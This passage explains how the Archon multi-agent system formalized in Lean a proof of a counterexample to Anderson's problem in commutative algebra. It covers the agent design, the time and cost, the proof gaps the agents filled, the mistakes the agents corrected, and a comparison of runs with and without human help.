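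- **Scaffolding.** Archon splits the proof into files, writes the statements of the definitions and lemmas in Lean, and puts a `sorry` wherever a proof is missing.
- **Proving.** It replaces each `sorry` with a proof, and revises the division into lemmas if it gets stuck.
- **Verification and polish.** It confirms that the project compiles without any `sorry` or added axioms, then shortens proofs and extracts lemmas that it could use again.

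An early version used a single agent, which became less persistent in long sessions as records of its failed attempts piled up in its context. The team therefore split the work between two kinds of agents. A plan agent starts with a fresh context, breaks the work into tasks and suggests how to approach them. One or more Lean agents then write the proofs. When a Lean agent gets stuck, it reports to the plan agent, which changes the strategy.

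On larger projects, the agents sometimes forgot which approaches had failed and tried them again. Before the work on Anderson's problem, the team shortened the sessions, had each agent write a summary at the end, and added a review agent. The review agent compares recent sessions and can detect when a proof has stalled for several in a row.

The agents can also use LeanSearch, a search engine for Mathlib, to check whether the library already contains a result. For help with the mathematics, a Lean agent can query another language model, usually one of Google's Gemini models, or start a longer run of Rethlas.

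The team first tried Archon on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions were not yet public. Archon formalized OpenAI's written proofs for two of them. Problem 6 took 30 hours and $750 without any help, and Problem 4 took 50 hours, $1,200 and one hint from a person.

### Size, time and cost

The finished project for Anderson's problem has 19,448 lines of Lean code in 42 files. It includes results from six papers, by Anderson, Farley, Jensen, Heitmann, Loepp and Chevalley. Archon also formalized Chevalley's theorem that complete local rings are quasi-complete, although the proof does not need it.

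About 15,000 of the lines are for Jensen's construction, which Rethlas's written proof covers with a single citation. Its main parts correspond to the steps of the construction:

| Part of the code | Content |
|---|---|
| `NSubring` | the definition of N-subrings |
| `Adjoin` | adding transcendental elements |
| `CloseUp` | closing up finitely generated ideals |
| `KrullDomain` | unique factorization in an intersection of two rings |
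| `TransfiniteUnion` | unions at limit steps |
| `Construction` | the transfinite recursion |
| `Application` | the application to T |

Archon ran for about 80 hours over a week. Ju and colleagues asked Mathlib contributors how fast an expert works and estimated 150 to 250 lines a day. At that rate, an expert would need between 78 and 130 working days to write Archon's 19,448 lines. The comparison probably overstates Archon's advantage, because its code is wordier than an expert's would be.

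Archon used about 70% of one week's quota on each of three Claude subscriptions, which cost $200 a month each. A week of one subscription costs about $46, so the usage was worth a little under $100.

AcademicJobs instead reports about $1,400 in API costs, without giving a source. An API charges for the amount of text a model processes, but the subscriptions had a fixed price, so $1,400 is not what the team paid. It could be an estimate of what the same work would have cost through an API. The two FirstProof runs cost about $25 an hour, which would come to roughly $2,000 for 80 hours.

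AI systems have since completed much larger formalizations. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days, largely autonomously. The proof has 13 million lines, over 600 times as many as Archon's project. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool on it.

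### Gaps in the written proof

Rethlas's proof identifies T with a ring of power series in u and v by setting x = uv, y = u² and z = v². It does not show that this map is injective, which requires that the substitution send only multiples of x² − yz in Cx,y,z to zero. Archon filled this gap by dividing each series that maps to zero by x² − yz, constructing the quotient one coefficient at a time.

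To see how this works, suppose that a power series F in x, y and z becomes zero under the substitution. Two monomials become the same monomial in u and v exactly when we can get from one to the other by repeatedly replacing yz with x², or the reverse. The monomials therefore fall into finite lists of the form

p_0, p_1, ..., p_L,

where each p_(t+1) is p_t with one factor yz replaced by x², and L is the number of times this is possible. Let a_t be the coefficient of p_t in F. Since F becomes zero, a_0 + a_1 + ... + a_L = 0.

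We want a power series G with F = (x² − yz)G. Let q_t be p_t divided by yz, for t < L, and let g_t be its coefficient in G. Multiplying q_t by yz gives p_t, and multiplying it by x² gives p_(t+1). Comparing coefficients, we need

a_0 = −g_0, a_t = g_(t−1) − g_t for 0 < t < L, and a_L = g_(L−1).

The first two equations give g_t = −(a_0 + ... + a_t). The last equation then holds because the coefficients a_t sum to zero. If L = 0, there is nothing to solve, because a_0 is already zero. For example, F = x²y − y²z has p_0 = y²z and p_1 = x²y, with coefficients −1 and 1. This gives g_0 = 1 and q_0 = y, so F = (x² − yz)y.

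Archon also filled the gap in Rethlas's argument that T has as many elements as C, which relied only on C being uncountable. Let c be the number of elements of C and ℵ0 the number of whole numbers. Since c = 2^ℵ0, the number of power series over C is

c^ℵ0 = (2^ℵ0)^ℵ0 = 2^(ℵ0·ℵ0) = 2^ℵ0 = c.

Archon recognized that the argument depends on this property of c, and found the corresponding lemma in Mathlib.

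### Zorn's lemma and the continuum hypothesis

Archon's first attempt at Jensen's construction failed. The papers by Jensen, Loepp and Heitmann describe a transfinite recursion but leave much of the bookkeeping to the reader. Archon tried to avoid the recursion with Zorn's lemma, by which a partially ordered set has a maximal element if every chain in it has an upper bound.

Zorn's lemma does not apply to the N-subrings of T, because the union of a long enough chain of them can have as many elements as C, and it is then no longer an N-subring. There is also no maximal N-subring, since each one has fewer elements than C and we can always enlarge it by a generic element. The proof also needs to control what each intermediate ring contains, but Zorn's lemma provides only a final object.

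Archon's attempt also mistakenly assumed that every set with fewer elements than C is countable. This assumption is the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove. If it is false, some steps of the recursion have uncountably many predecessors, though still fewer than |C|. The rings at these steps can be uncountable, so an argument for countable rings does not cover them.

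Both mistakes became apparent when Archon could not prove later steps. The bounds on the sizes of the rings and the conditions at the limit steps did not hold. Archon identified the two causes without human help, although the papers contain no warning about either.

It then rebuilt the construction over several sessions, changing many interdependent files. The new version uses an explicit recursion and counts elements without assuming the continuum hypothesis. Each step stores its ring, the preceding stage, and proofs that the new ring is a permitted extension, has the required ideals closed up, and is small enough.

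### Kaplansky's criterion

Closing up an ideal requires a proof that the ring B, an intersection of two simpler rings, is a UFD. Heitmann proves this with the theory of Krull domains, which are intersections of discrete valuation rings such that every nonzero element is a unit in all but finitely many of them. Mathlib had no definition of Krull domains, so Archon would have had to build the theory first. It instead used Irving Kaplansky's criterion that a domain is a UFD exactly when every nonzero prime ideal contains a prime element. None of the papers in the project mentions this criterion explicitly.

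In a UFD, every nonzero prime ideal contains a prime element, because any nonzero element of the ideal is a product of primes and one of those primes must lie in the ideal. For the converse, suppose that some nonzero nonunit a is not a product of primes. Then no multiple of a is a unit or a product of primes, since a nonunit that divides a product of primes is itself such a product. Zorn's lemma therefore gives an ideal that contains a and is as large as possible without containing a unit or a product of primes. Such an ideal is always prime, and it contains no prime element.

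To apply the criterion to B, let P be a nonzero prime ideal of B, and let y_1 and y_2 be the generators of the ideal being closed up. As in the earlier proof, the prime factors of y_1y_2 stay prime in B, and inverting y_1y_2 turns B into a UFD. If P contains y_1y_2, it contains one of these prime factors. Otherwise, P generates a nonzero prime ideal in that UFD, so this ideal contains a prime element. Clearing denominators and dividing out the prime factors of y_1y_2 turns this element into one that lies in P and is prime in B.

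Archon also worked around a gap in Mathlib in FirstProof Problem 4. The written proof uses the residue theorem from complex analysis, but Mathlib did not have the contour integration that the theorem needs. Archon instead used the Euler–Jacobi formula, an identity about the roots of a polynomial, which gives the required value by algebra alone.

### A comparison with human help

Ju and colleagues also tested whether help from a mathematician would speed up the formalization. They went back to a point where three statements, all connected to unique factorization in B, still lacked proofs, and started two runs from there. The run in which they gave Archon a proof outline written by a person finished in one session of 2 hours and 12 minutes. The run without the outline took 3 hours and 43 minutes over two sessions.

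The outline followed Heitmann's route through Krull domains. Archon continued with Kaplansky's criterion and used only the observations in the outline that helped with both approaches.

The run without the outline took about 70% longer, so the outline cut the time by about 41%. AcademicJobs wrongly reports a 70% cut. Each version was run only once, and an AI agent's time can vary when it repeats a task, so the outline may have had a smaller effect or none. The times also don't include the work of writing the outline.

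Human help made a clearer difference in FirstProof Problem 4, where one step concerns the location of a polynomial's roots. Archon spent a long time trying to use Rouché's theorem, a result from complex analysis that Mathlib lacked. After a person told it to "use Vieta's formulas," which express a polynomial's coefficients in terms of its roots, Archon finished the step within an hour.

### What people did

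While Archon formalized the proof of the counterexample, people intervened only to download paywalled papers into the project's reference folder. Archon converted the files to text itself. People also reviewed the 30-line specification, and they had designed Archon and written its general instructions beforehand. One of these instructions was for the plan agent to follow the steps of written sources that seemed trustworthy, which saved considerable time. A later version of Archon lets mathematicians lock a statement so that no agent can change it.

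Ju and colleagues report that when a step was hard, Archon often put it off or looked for loosely related material before trying to prove it. Telling it to keep working on the step helped, but holding it strictly to the original proof could be a mistake, because it would have missed the shorter route through Kaplansky's criterion.

The other weakness is the quality of the code. Many proofs run to hundreds of lines because Archon spells out each step of the written argument instead of using Lean's more compact commands. Its lemmas are usually too specific to reuse elsewhere, and their names often do not follow Mathlib's conventions. These problems do not affect the proof's correctness, but people would have to do substantial work on the code before Mathlib could include it.
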